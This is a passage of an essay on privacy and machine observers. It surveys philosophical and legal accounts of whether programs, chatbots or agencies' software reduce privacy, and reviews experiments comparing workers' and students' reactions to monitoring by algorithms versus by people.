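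A toy can make people feel watched too. Before Christmas, many American parents put out a doll called the Elf on the Shelf and tell their children that it is watching them. In *Schrödinger's Robot*, the legal scholar Kerr (2019) denied that the elf by itself reduces anyone's privacy, because it cannot form beliefs. He said the same of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, as it was in 2019. He thought some other machines could form beliefs, and that they reduce people's privacy without being conscious.

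### Machines with beliefs

Kerr starts from the philosopher David Matheson's definition of privacy, under which a person has privacy about a fact, in relation to an observer, if and only if the observer does not know that fact. Kerr then follows Martijn Blaauw, who thinks that a justified true belief is enough to reduce privacy, even if it falls short of full knowledge, and that the loss grows as the observer becomes more certain or learns more facts.

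Kerr uses reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, to explain how a machine could have a justified belief. Someone might see that a woman is pregnant, or infer it from the lotion, supplements and large bag in her shopping trolley. A program could reach the same conclusion from the same purchases. Kerr sees no reason to say that only the human has learned her secret if the program's method is reliable and its conclusion is correct.

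Reliability is not enough for knowledge, since a thermometer is reliable but does not know the temperature. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars concluded that an observer must also recognise its own reliability. Kerr objects that this would exclude young children and animals. He prefers Robert Brandom's weaker condition, that the observer must have the relevant concepts and understand what would support the belief. Kerr's example of a machine that meets this condition is Xavier, a robot built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, which constantly revised its estimate of its location, allowing for faulty sensors and closed doors.

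Xavier is a poor example of such an observer because its estimates were about its own position, and adjusting a probability falls far short of grasping a reason. A current language model is a better example because it can identify which sentence on a page suggests that the writer is hiding something, and what would count against that idea. Critics who share Searle's doubts will answer that the model is only producing more words.

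The theory also has an awkward result when a model is wrong. Kerr's definition concerns true facts, so a model that wrongly concludes that the writer drinks at work has not reduced the writer's privacy about drinking at work, even if the writer loses their job as a result.

The hardest case for Kerr may be a model that deletes everything immediately. If it forms a belief about the writer while it composes a reply, the writer has less privacy for a few seconds and then gets it back. Similarly, if the neighbour read the page and then lost all memory of it, the neighbour would still have known its contents for a moment. But the case weakens Kerr's reason for caring about the loss. He stresses that machines act on their beliefs and so change people's prospects in life, and he thinks a robot sealed in a steel box is still dangerous if it can affect the world outside. A model that only answers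 the writer and then forgets changes nobody's prospects, except perhaps the writer's.

### The company as the one who knows

Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* (2007) that whether a program breaches someone's privacy by reading their email depends on what the program is "both able and empowered to do" with the information. They consider it irrelevant that no person has read the email. In many cases, the law already treats an employer as knowing what an employee learns at work. If a doctor knows that a patient is ill and does nothing, the hospital can be liable. Chopra and White would apply the same rule to programs, making a company responsible for what its program knows.

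The rule has two steps, which *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005) distinguishes. The first is deciding when a program knows something, and the second is deciding when its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) knows it too. The argument therefore still needs a sense in which programs know things. Chopra's test of the opened safe provides one, and it doesn't require the program to be conscious.

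The rule is meant to defeat the "Google defense", the claim that only a program looked. In 1995, for instance, federal prosecutors tracking hackers scanned the email on Harvard's network, and the US attorney said this violated nobody's privacy because programs had done the scanning. Under Chopra and White's rule, the government could not have used that excuse.

Their test gives a plausible answer about a model that deletes everything immediately. Chopra says in The Nation that the problem is what programs do with data, not that data read only by a machine sits on a company's hard drive. If the model can only reply and then delete the data, the company has gained almost nothing it could use.

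But suppose the company also lets the model alert its staff to threats of violence. The model reads the page about drinking, finds no threat, replies and deletes everything. It has done exactly what the first model did, but it could have sent the page to a person. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, suggests that this ability is what matters, because an agent that has acquired the data can disclose it. Elliott and Soifer would say the writer ran a risk but lost nothing. Chopra and White can reply that people reasonably care about what an observer could do, but it is odd for the writer's privacy to depend on a tool the model never used.

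Attribution also has legal limits. Chopra notes that duties of confidentiality can prevent an agent's knowledge from counting as its principal's. Kerr doubts that the approach works when no human is involved, since there is then nobody the knowledge could belong to. A company can still be liable in that situation, but a court's decision that it "knows" about the writer's drinking doesn't make anyone at the company think less of the writer. Chopra and White's argument therefore does more to protect people's security interests than to show that they have lost privacy itself.

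### The extended agent

In his University of Vienna master's thesis, *Taking Diaries and Analyzing Every Word*, Sattlecker (2022) tries to show that the organisation actually gains access, and not only in the legal sense. He relies on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook, which he always carries and trusts. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents count among his beliefs.

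Sattlecker imagines that Otto has a digital notebook that searches Linda's computer and makes notes about her private life, some of which Otto has not read. Sattlecker argues that the unread notes play the same role as if Otto had memorised them, so Otto and his notebook together have already accessed Linda's information. He likewise argues that when the NSA's software analyses a message, it does what an employee would otherwise have done, and that the agency has accessed the message even if none of its staff ever reads it.

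One objection is that an agency has no single mind at its centre to play the role Otto plays with his notebook. Sattlecker answers that people working together towards a common goal can share intentions, which may be enough. The unread notes are a bigger problem, because Otto wrote the entries in his original notebook himself but has no idea what the new notes say about Linda. A person who owns an encyclopaedia does not already believe everything in it, even if they can easily look things up.

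Suppose the digital notebook analyses Linda's files and deletes its notes before Otto can look at them. Otto can't consult the notes, so they fail the test that made the original notebook part of his mind. But Sattlecker also argues that analysis by software counts as access because it replaces a human reader, and a human reader who forgot everything straight away would still have had access. The first point suggests that observer (c) takes no privacy from the writer and the second suggests that it does, so Sattlecker would have to decide which matters more.

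A further difficulty is whose agent a chatbot is. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law article, distinguishes what an AI system can do from its relationship to the person it represents. Someone who consults a chatbot every day, trusts it and relies on its memory is much like Otto with his notebook. If the chatbot is part of that person's mind, confiding in it is like writing in a diary, and no other observer has learned anything, whereas if it is part of the company that provides it, confiding in it is like talking to an employee. Most commercial chatbots work for both the user and the company, so Sattlecker's theory and Chopra and White's can each support either answer.

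## Privacy as control, as appropriate flow and as protection from power

Some theorists define privacy as control over information or as its appropriate flow, and others worry mainly about the power that observers gain. It matters less to these theorists whether a model understands what it reads. On most versions of their views, a person could lose something important by being observed by a machine that understands nothing.

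### Control over who finds out

In 1967 the privacy scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of people and institutions to decide "when, how, and to what extent information about them is communicated to others". Regulators have favoured this idea of privacy as control. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, the US Federal Trade Commission treats control as a guiding principle, and consent is central to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

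Suppose the writer gives the page about drinking to each of the four observers. The neighbour can tell the whole street and the distant employee can copy the page into a report, so in both cases the writer has less say over who finds out. The company that logs its chats can have its staff read the page later, so the writer loses some control as soon as the page is saved. The writer gives up very little control to the model that keeps nothing, because no copy remains after the reply for anybody to pass on. Westin's definition therefore distinguishes the two models by whether the text is saved, regardless of whether either model understands it.

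Control can also be a burden. Stanford CIS warns that control alone cannot solve modern privacy problems, because "people can only do so much". Someone who has to find the training, memory and deletion settings of every chatbot they use has control in principle but may have little in practice. In Boston Review, the law professor William Simon objects that defenders of privacy value individual control so highly that they neglect sharing and sociability.

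### An unopened diary and a secret freely told

These complaints concern how useful control is, but Macnish objects that privacy does not consist in control. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him she kept it safe and did not open it. During that half-hour he had no control over the diary, since he could not have stopped her from reading it. But she did not read it, so Macnish thinks he lost no privacy.

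Similar examples go back to 1975, when the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls. She thought he would not violate her right to privacy until he pointed it at her house. Macnish thought the NSA and GCHQ were in much the same position as the stranger for most of the messages they held, except that the agencies had collected the messages deliberately.

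The philosopher William Parent raised the opposite problem. A man who freely tells a friend every intimate fact about himself has been in control throughout, so a control theorist seems committed to saying that he has lost no privacy.

In *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control*, Lundgren argues that a control theorist can solve either problem but not both. The theorist can say that the talkative man has lost privacy because he has less control now that his friend might repeat what he said. But the stranger might equally have read the diary, so by that reasoning the diary's owner lost privacy too. Alternatively, the theorist can measure privacy by whether other people respect a person's claim to control. The diary's owner then lost no privacy, because the stranger respected that claim. But a loyal friend respects it as well, so the talkative man has lost no privacy either.

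### Being the source

Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, replies that both problems come from a mistaken idea of control. In an example he borrows from John Locke, a man happily stays in a room because he likes the company, without knowing that the only door is locked. The man has no effective choice about staying, but he stays because he wants to. Menges says the man has "source control" over what he does, and that privacy involves this kind of control but does not require effective choice. On this account, a person has privacy about a fact if and only if, should the fact reach anyone else, the person is the right kind of source of its reaching them.

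The diary's owner has lost effective choice. But he keeps his privacy, because the stranger has learned nothing from the diary and he could still be the first to tell her what it contains. The talkative man also keeps his privacy, because he freely chose to tell his friend the facts. Menges quotes the philosopher Julie Inness, who says that in such cases we are including another person "within our realm of privacy". Menges contrasts this with someone who confesses under a truth drug, who does lose privacy because the drug has undermined their control.

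Menges applies this view even to personal information that someone chooses to make public. In a 2015 lecture, the philosopher Peter Railton spoke about his own depression and then let others put the text online. Menges thinks it far from obvious that Railton diminished his privacy. On this view, Railton gave up secrecy and the ability to decide who would find out.

This reply saves the definition but has a serious drawback, because privacy no longer measures how much other people know. On this account, someone who freely and with full understanding tells the whole world everything has as much privacy as a hermit. The account also offers little help to the writer deciding whether to confide in the neighbour or the chatbot, since the writer loses no privacy either way if the choice is free and informed.

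"Informed" is an important condition, however. Menges accepts that many people who expose their lives online do lose privacy, partly because they don't understand how the platform works. Someone who types the page into a chatbot believing that no employee will read it must also lose privacy if an employee then does. A writer who knew about the reviewers and went ahead anyway would be in a different position, so the writer's understanding matters most here.

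The observer's nature still matters on Menges's account, though, because, as Sattlecker points out, Menges shares Macnish's assumption that only human access can diminish privacy. If a program copies the page from the writer's computer without permission, this assumption implies that the writer loses no privacy until a person looks, whereas Westin's definition implies an immediate loss. A control theorist who wants to say that machines can take people's privacy therefore has reason to prefer Westin's older account, but must then accept what it implies about the diary.

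Menges also does not fully define "the right kind of source". He gives the example of a person who wants to share something and also wants to have that desire, but says he does not know the correct condition. Lundgren suspects that any account that passes both tests has become an access account under another name, because only actual access ever changes what it implies about privacy. Menges answers that access matters on his account only when it removes source control, which is why confiding in a friend makes no difference to privacy.

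Another way out is to define privacy and the right to privacy differently. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, argue that there is at least some reason to prefer a control account of the right. Mainz (2021), in *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, combines this with an access account of privacy itself. People have privacy to the extent that others lack certain kinds of access to their information, but their right is violated only if they lack what he calls "Negative Control", roughly the ability to stop a person who tries to get the information. The stranger never tried to read the diary, so its owner has not lost any privacy to her, and she has not violated the owner's right.

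Mainz's condition for a violation may be too strict. If the writer catches the neighbour reading the page and could easily take it back, but is too embarrassed to move, the neighbour still seems to be doing wrong, even though the writer hasn't lost the ability to take the page back. Separating the right to privacy from the concept of privacy is still useful, because it allows for a loss of privacy that violates nobody's rights.

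### Whether control and access pick out the same cases

In *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy*, Asgarinia (2023) argues that Menges's and Macnish's accounts, once each is repaired, agree about when people lose privacy and differ only about why.

Asgarinia's main example is Annabel, who has a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep private. Annabel gives her DNA to a study of a different, more common disease. If a researcher finds a gene linked to type 1 diabetes, he has learned the sort of thing she gave the sample for. But if he works out that she has the rare disorder, Asgarinia thinks Annabel has lost privacy, even though she gave the DNA willingly. Asgarinia says Menges's account gives the wrong answer because it depends only on whether Annabel wanted to share the original sample.

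That is a little unfair to Menges, because his definition concerns particular pieces of information. He could reply that the disorder is a separate fact, and that Annabel was not the right kind of source of that fact's flow to the researcher. Asgarinia considers this reply and answers that Menges never discusses what people want others to infer.

She revises his account so that a person loses privacy when someone else obtains or infers information against the person's preferences. She revises Macnish's so that access reduces privacy only if the person intends to keep the information private, or the observer has reason to think so. She then compares all four versions on six cases:

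| Case | Menges's account | Macnish's account | Both revised accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger is determined to read a diary, but its owner then asks her to | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| The wind blows a diary out of a bag, and a pedestrian reads some of it while picking it up | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| A researcher finds the diabetes gene in Annabel's DNA | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| A researcher finds Annabel's rare disorder | No loss | Loss | Loss |
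| A stranger returns a diary unopened | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| A visitor reads a man's private diary but misses the clues to a secret affair | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Asgarinia has given each account the condition it lacked, which helps explain why they agree in the last column. Macnish's account now depends on what the person wants, and Menges's on what another person finds out.

The revised definitions, read literally, can also still disagree. Suppose the writer talks openly about the drinking and does not mind who knows, but the neighbour has good reason to think it is a secret and reads the page anyway. The neighbour has gained access to something he had reason to think was private, so the writer loses privacy on the revised access account. But the neighbour has not acted against the writer's preferences, so the writer loses no privacy on the revised control account.

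Even if the accounts agreed perfectly, the question about machines would remain. Both revised definitions require another agent to obtain the information, and Macnish requires that agent to understand it. Asgarinia's argument could show that consent and access both matter without settling whether a language model counts as that agent.

Her Annabel example suggests a risk for people who use chatbots. A user may ask only whether shaky hands in the morning are a bad sign, and get an answer. If the company's software also infers a drinking problem from the wording and saves that inference, the user has supplied the evidence for a fact they never chose to share. Mainz would find no violation of a right here if the company had obtained the message legitimately. In his example, Facebook legitimately learns who someone's friends are and how those friends vote, and infers that person's own politics.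 Asgarinia could accept that no right is violated and still call the inference a loss, since she makes no claim about rights.

### Information in its proper setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks that what privacy requires depends on the setting, whereas both sides of this debate look for a single condition that holds everywhere. She describes the right to privacy as a "right to appropriate flow of information", and calls this appropriate flow contextual integrity. Medicine, schools, families and markets each have their own norms about who may pass what information to whom. These norms deserve some initial respect because they help each setting serve its purpose. For instance, patients who expect doctors to keep quiet are more likely to tell them what they need to know.

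Register and colleagues describe any such norm using five parameters. The comparison below applies them to a patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking and to the same patient telling a chatbot.

| Parameter | Telling a doctor | Telling a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The patient |
| Recipient | The doctor | A model and the company that runs it |
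| Information type | Facts that bear on the patient's health | The same facts, and whatever else the patient types or the system infers |
| Transmission rule | Medical confidentiality, with exceptions such as serious danger to someone | The company's privacy policy and the user's settings |

In Register and colleagues' summary, the recipient may be a "person or system", so information can flow inappropriately even if no person ever sees it. We can judge whether a flow is appropriate without first deciding whether the system understands the information. The kind of recipient still matters, but it is only one of five parameters.

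A machine can alter the others as well. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read minds. She would learn things patients had not chosen to tell her, and this would break a norm of medicine even if she kept every secret. Software that infers a client's mental state from their face and tone of voice does something similar. A new recipient can also change the terms on which people share information. If clients confide in a therapist partly because she can empathise with them, a therapist program that can't empathise removes part of their reason for confiding.

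On this theory, each of the four observers could receive the page appropriately or inappropriately. The neighbour who hears about the drinking as a friend has done nothing unusual, but would break the norms of friendship by announcing it at a party. A distant employee is a strange recipient for a confession, and most people who write one do not imagine him reading it. The model that keeps nothing is a new kind of recipient, but the information goes no further. When the company keeps logs, each later use, such as a reviewer's check for abuse, the training of a new model or a sale to an insurer, is a further flow that needs its own assessment.

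A new flow can be acceptable, and Nissenbaum proposes a procedure, the augmented decision heuristic, for deciding whether it is. The first step is to identify what has changed and which established norm the change breaks. The next is to assess how the change affects the purposes of the setting, the interests of the people involved, and wider social and political aims. If the effects are unfavourable on balance, she recommends against the change.

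For the patient who drinks, the main change is that a company's policy replaces medical confidentiality. The purpose of medicine is the patient's health. The new flow of information serves that purpose if the patient tells the chatbot about symptoms they would have hidden from a doctor, and it warns them that stopping drinking suddenly could be dangerous. It doesn't if the patient leaves out the drinking for fear of the company's records. One could also judge parts of the arrangement separately, for example by accepting the model as a recipient but rejecting the insurer.

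Some of these assessments are difficult, such as one that Register and colleagues discuss, in which a therapist program has to decide when a client is dangerous enough to report. If the program reports too readily, it breaks confidences needlessly, and if it is too slow, someone may get hurt. A client who doesn't know where the threshold is may also say less.

Nissenbaum's theory works best where norms are well established, and there are hardly any for confiding in a chatbot. Users might think of the chatbot as a doctor, a diary, a search engine or a friend, and each comparison brings different norms. The legal scholar Ari Waldman objects that Nissenbaum does not explain what makes a context private. His own answer is a relationship of trust, though it is unclear whether a person can trust a chatbot or only rely on it, as one relies on a lock.

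Old norms may also be bad. Simon complains that defenders of privacy are sentimental about past convention and overlook what new technologies could contribute to order and justice. Nissenbaum's heuristic is meant to deal with this by allowing a new practice to override an old norm. But the result then depends mostly on the purposes against which one judges the practice, so people who disagree about those purposes will disagree about the result.

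### The power to look

In political philosophy, republicans (unrelated to the American party) hold that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. Philip Pettit, who developed the modern version of this view, calls such power domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could do so whenever he liked.

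On this view, it matters that the diary's owner depended for half an hour on the stranger being considerate, even though the stranger never opened it. An agency that stores everyone's messages and could read any of them at will is in the master's position, however rarely it looks. People still depend on its restraint, even if its officers are honest and the software that sorts the messages understands nothing.

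The four observers differ here mainly in what they could do and who could stop them. The neighbour who has read the page has some power over the writer for as long as he remembers it, because he could tell the writer's employer. The distant employee has less if he doesn't know whose page it is, though his company may know. A company that keeps logs gains power as soon as it saves them. The model that keeps nothing gives nobody any power, provided that the claim is true and the company cannot change the practice without notice.

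An obvious difficulty for the republican view is that almost anyone could spy on almost anyone. A neighbour with a ladder could look through a bedroom window, but people do not usually think he dominates them. Republicans can answer that the law restrains the neighbour, and that only unchecked power counts as domination. If so, the logged chats need an outside check, such as a warrant requirement or an independent auditor. A log of staff access that reviewers cannot alter, like the one Anthropic describes, restrains the reviewers but restrains the company much less, unless someone outside can inspect it.

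Simon thinks privacy advocates take distrust of the state too far. Many of them also want a government that regulates business and runs generous welfare programmes, which it can hardly do without knowing a good deal about people. Republican theorists can answer this better than most, since they object to unaccountable power and can accept a tax office that answers to courts and voters.

Withholding information does not always strengthen a person's position either. Sattlecker points out that when one side of a bargain cannot share relevant facts, both sides may be worse off. A sober applicant who cannot prove it may pay as much for insurance as a heavy drinker.

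### Political speech

The danger is greater when the people being watched are supposed to hold the observer to account. In January 2015, New York police officers monitored a Black Lives Matter protest at Grand Central Station, photographing individual participants and recording their movements. The protesters had chosen to be seen and heard, so it is hard to say the police discovered anything private about them.

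One democratic argument against such surveillance starts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that political decisions are legitimate only if citizens can debate them freely, by giving reasons and judging one another's. Suppose a woman at a rally argues for a change in environmental policy while plain-clothes officers write down her points. The officers treat her argument as evidence of what she believes and might do next, rather than weighing it as an argument.

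She can no longer make the argument without also supplying that evidence. This harms the debate even if the police never punish anyone. If she knows about it, she has a reason to choose words that will look harmless in a police file. Her audience can work this out too, so it has less reason to believe that she is saying what she thinks.

Replacing the officers with a program that transcribes speeches would not remove the problem, because the woman would have the same reason to be careful about what she says as long as the record could affect how the authorities treat her later. But the argument depends on the speaker or the audience suspecting that someone is keeping a record. Surveillance that nobody suspected would not change the debate, though it would still give the police unchecked power over the speakers.

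### Whether these are accounts of privacy

Domination and loss of privacy can each occur without the other. An employer who can dismiss people on a whim dominates them even if he knows nothing about their private lives. A dying person who reads a stranger's diary and tells nobody gains no significant power, but the diarist still loses some privacy. The republican view therefore explains why it is dangerous for companies and governments to store what people write, but it does not define privacy. The democratic argument is even further from a definition, since it covers what people deliberately say in public.

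Contextual integrity comes closer to describing privacy, but it also covers more than privacy. A therapist who learns that a client is about to attack someone, and tells nobody, has broken her profession's rule about when to pass information on. Few people would say that her silence has reduced the client's privacy.

Control has the best claim to be an account of privacy itself, because people naturally describe a private matter as one that is theirs to share. But Westin's version implies that the diary's owner has less privacy even while nobody is reading it, and Menges's implies that a man who has told everyone everything still has all his privacy. Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, notes that critics of control accounts rarely explain why control seems so important if privacy is something else. One plausible explanation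 is that people usually protect their privacy through control.

Macnish thinks the choice of words has practical consequences. Critics who accuse the agencies of invading everybody's privacy let them reply that analysts read only a few of the messages. The agencies cannot answer a complaint about risk or unchecked power that way. But a narrow definition of privacy could leave people unprotected where the law covers only "privacy". The European Union's regulation largely avoids this problem by protecting personal data, and it applies to storage and automated processing whether or not anyone has looked at the data.

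## How people react to being watched by software and by people

People can suffer from the sense of being watched, whatever the watcher does with what it learns. Calo calls this subjective privacy harm and distinguishes it from the objective harm of having information used against one. In an interview on the Stanford CIS website, he compared the two to assault and battery. In law, assault is the fear of a blow and battery is the blow itself, and either can occur without the other. His examples of subjective harm in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* range from a landlord listening in on tenants to generalised government surveillance.

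Subjective harm doesn't require a real observer. The Open University's *Privacy Harms* gives the example of a dummy camera in a workplace. Employees who think it is real may feel watched and behave differently.

Calo thinks that machines with human features can have a similar effect. In *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010), he describes Ms. Dewey, the virtual host of a Microsoft search engine. She appeared on video behind the search box, reacted to what users typed, and tapped on the screen if they took too long. Calo's concern is her resemblance to a person, rather than the logging of searches, which Microsoft presumably did as other search engines did. He cites experiments in which people presented themselves in a better light when a virtual person appeared on the screen, and others in which the mere presence of eyes made people pay for their coffee more often on an honour system. According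 to Calo, such effects persist even when experimenters stress that no person will see the results.

*Peeping HALs* (Calo, 2010) argues that a humanoid robot's presence signals to people that they are not alone, even if the robot collects nothing for any human. It concludes that a machine can take away someone's solitude without passing on any information. Encryption and anonymisation can't prevent this, because they only protect data.

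The coffee payments show that people behave better in front of a pair of eyes, but they don't show that people feel a loss of privacy. Calo's evidence also mostly concerns machines that look or sound human, whereas the software that monitors employees usually has no face. Such software is common. Scientific American reports that its global market is expected to exceed $4 billion in 2026, and cites a 2022 investigation which found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity. Psychologists have directly compared monitoring by software with monitoring by people, and their results seem to conflict.

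### Two sets of experiments

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments with 3,499 participants in total. In each comparison, a device or app tracked the same behaviour whether an algorithm or a person analysed the data.

In the first experiment, 117 students chose how an app would track them while they took a standardised test. On average, they rated the version run by an algorithm 5.10 out of 7 and the version with a human analyst 3.81, and 79% chose the algorithm. The effect size was 0.64. (This measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

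In the second, 215 MBA students considered two job offers with the same pay and benefits. Both companies used electronic badges to track employees' social interactions, but one had an algorithm analyse the data and the other had an analyst do it. The students were more likely to accept the job with the algorithm (3.54 against 2.66, *d* = 0.54). They expected to feel more autonomous there and to worry less about what others thought of them. A statistical analysis was consistent with Raveendhran and Fast's explanation that people feel freer when software tracks them because they expect less judgement from it.

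People who prefer software to a human analyst may still dislike both. Jobs with either kind of monitoring scored below the midpoint of the scale, and in a follow-up study people preferred a company that did no monitoring. In the fourth experiment, 82% of those who imagined a job without monitoring liked the situation, compared with 47% of those who imagined being tracked by an algorithm and about 41% of those who imagined being tracked by a person.

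Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people reacted worse to being monitored by software than by a person. In their first study, 107 people recalled one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them and another when AI had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under the AI (*d* = 0.32) and wanting to resist it more (*d* = 0.31).

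The researchers then had groups of students meet on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. Some groups believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had created and named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone thinking up attractions for the park.

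This study had 157 students. Of those monitored by the supposed AI, 31% later criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those monitored by the assistant. The AI group also produced fewer ideas of their own (6.1 against 8.4, *d* = 0.52). But the assistant left the room and came back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI feed was there throughout and delivered it in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a third study, with 117 students. The AI group still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7, *d* = 0.43) and felt considerably less autonomous (*d* = 0.70).

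Schlund and Zitek adapted their questions about autonomy from Raveendhran and Fast's, so the wording is unlikely to explain why the results conflict. *Who's My Manager?* (Schlund and Zitek, 2021) had earlier studied privacy more directly in five experiments, and reported that monitoring by AI led employees to perceive an invasion of privacy and to resist.

### What the monitoring is for

People may mind software more when it evaluates them. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that counts someone's steps. If the watch misses a bicycle ride, a wearer who only wants to get fitter can ignore the mistake, but one whose insurance premium depends on the count can't.

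Schlund and Zitek tested this explanation in their fourth study, in which 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. An algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their own development. Raveendhran and Fast had run a similar test in their third experiment, with 1,101 employed adults who imagined wearing a badge at work. Some read that the company would use the data only for feedback, and others read that it would use the data to make decisions about staff. The table gives average scores out of 7.

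| Study and measure | Purpose | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, sense of autonomy | Feedback only | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Schlund and Zitek, sense of autonomy | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, willingness to accept tracking | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, willingness to accept tracking | Decisions about staff | 2.91 | 2.59 |

Participants were more comfortable when the monitoring was only for feedback. In Schlund and Zitek's study, people felt less autonomous when they were evaluated by software rather than by a person. When the monitoring was only for feedback, they felt slightly more autonomous under software, but that difference was not statistically significant. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiment, people preferred software even when the company would use the data against them, so the purpose of the monitoring does not fully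 explain why the two teams' findings about software differ. The teams also measured different things in these comparisons, and someone might accept a badge more readily when software does the monitoring without feeling any freer while wearing it.

A newer study casts further doubt on this explanation, because people objected to AI monitoring that was meant to protect workers. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults about an imaginary assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a system to prevent accidents. Depending on the version, trained supervisors, an AI or both would watch continuously for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Respondents thought the AI would be as effective as the supervisors but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. They also expected the worker to be slightly less satisfied with the job under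 the AI, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. Adding human supervisors to the AI made hardly any difference. These were opinions about somebody else's hypothetical job, so they show what people expect of AI monitoring more than how it feels.

There is also some evidence from a real workplace. According to TechTarget, Meta built an internal tool that monitored employees to help train its AI systems, but scaled it back in June 2026 after they objected.

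The findings may also conflict because the two teams gave the human observer different roles. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, a badge or app recorded people either way, so the human analyst was an additional observer. In Schlund and Zitek's Zoom studies, software replaced a person. Perhaps people dislike constant recording, and dislike it even more when a person reviews the results. That would explain both findings, and the Dutch respondents' unease about adding AI to human supervision. But it would not explain the result of Schlund and Zitek's telephone sales study, in which the same sample of calls went either to a person or to an algorithm. It also would not explain why the Dutch respondents were no more bothered by AI with supervisors than by AI alone.

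### Being judged and being misjudged

Raveendhran and Fast's participants worried that a person watching them would think badly of them. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people monitored by software worry that it will misunderstand them. Schlund and Zitek cite research showing that people expect algorithms to ignore context and individual circumstances, but overestimate how well other people can read their intentions.

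Some software watches students for signs of cheating during online exams. A student who stares at the wall may expect a teacher to recognise that she is thinking, but fear that the software will flag her. One student who had taken such exams said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". Some of the students on Zoom had similar complaints. One said that people "were just trying to think of ideas and the AI monitor went off".

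van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, also argue that the loss of context is central to how workers respond to algorithmic surveillance. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, on three occasions. A survey cannot establish cause as well as an experiment can, and none of these researchers ran the most direct test, which would be to let some participants explain themselves to the software and not others.

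If the explanation is right, people fear different things from software and human observers. Someone who worries about a colleague's low opinion is concerned with privacy itself, or how others see them. If they worry instead that software will score them unfairly, they are mainly concerned with the consequences, which is a security interest. An employee could easily have both worries, and would then prefer whichever observer worried them less in a particular situation.

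People may also become less afraid of being misunderstood by software as it improves. Schlund and Zitek note that they ran their studies before ChatGPT was available. People who have since seen a chatbot understand a long, muddled question may be less likely to think that software misses context.

In a more recent experiment, *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images in November 2024. They told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions, and paid a dollar for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image.

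Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). After adjusting for length, their captions were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the measure of quality. These workers were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers judged mainly by whether they pasted in text. The outside help did not seem to explain the drop in quality, because captions written with it tended to be better.

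Unlike the students on Zoom, the caption writers did not produce less under AI. They seem to have taken less care and felt freer to get help when no person would judge the result, which fits Raveendhran and Fast's account better. But ChatGPT only graded their finished work and did not watch them write it, and people may be more relaxed about being graded by an AI than about being watched by one.

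### Searches and cameras

People who feel watched may stop doing things that are legal, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked about the NSA's surveillance. Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker examined how people's internet searches changed after they learned that the agency had collected search queries. In *Privacy, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, Tucker (2019) reports a significant shift, even in searches that were merely embarrassing and would not have helped the government identify terrorists.

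Tucker uses this result to challenge a common assumption in economics, that people want privacy only because of what others may do with their data. The economist Hal Varian wrote in 1996 that he didn't really care who had his telephone number, as long as they didn't call during dinner to sell him insurance. Tucker argues that people also care about the collection itself, because they changed their searches even though serious consequences were very unlikely.

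It is harder to tell whether the searchers were avoiding software or people. They had learned that a government agency held their queries, and they may well have pictured an official reading them. Search companies had already kept records of queries for years. The government's access was new, although some people may also have just learned that anyone kept records.

The laboratory tasks took minutes, but domestic workers may be on camera for months. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including live-in nannies, for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. Many of the cameras could recognise people or detect a baby crying. The workers worried that employers would use the records to check how quickly they had responded, and that a break might look like laziness. One worker said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself". She felt that the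 camera was "watching what kind of person I am, not just what I do". She behaved as though the camera formed an impression of her, which Elliott and Soifer would say it does not.

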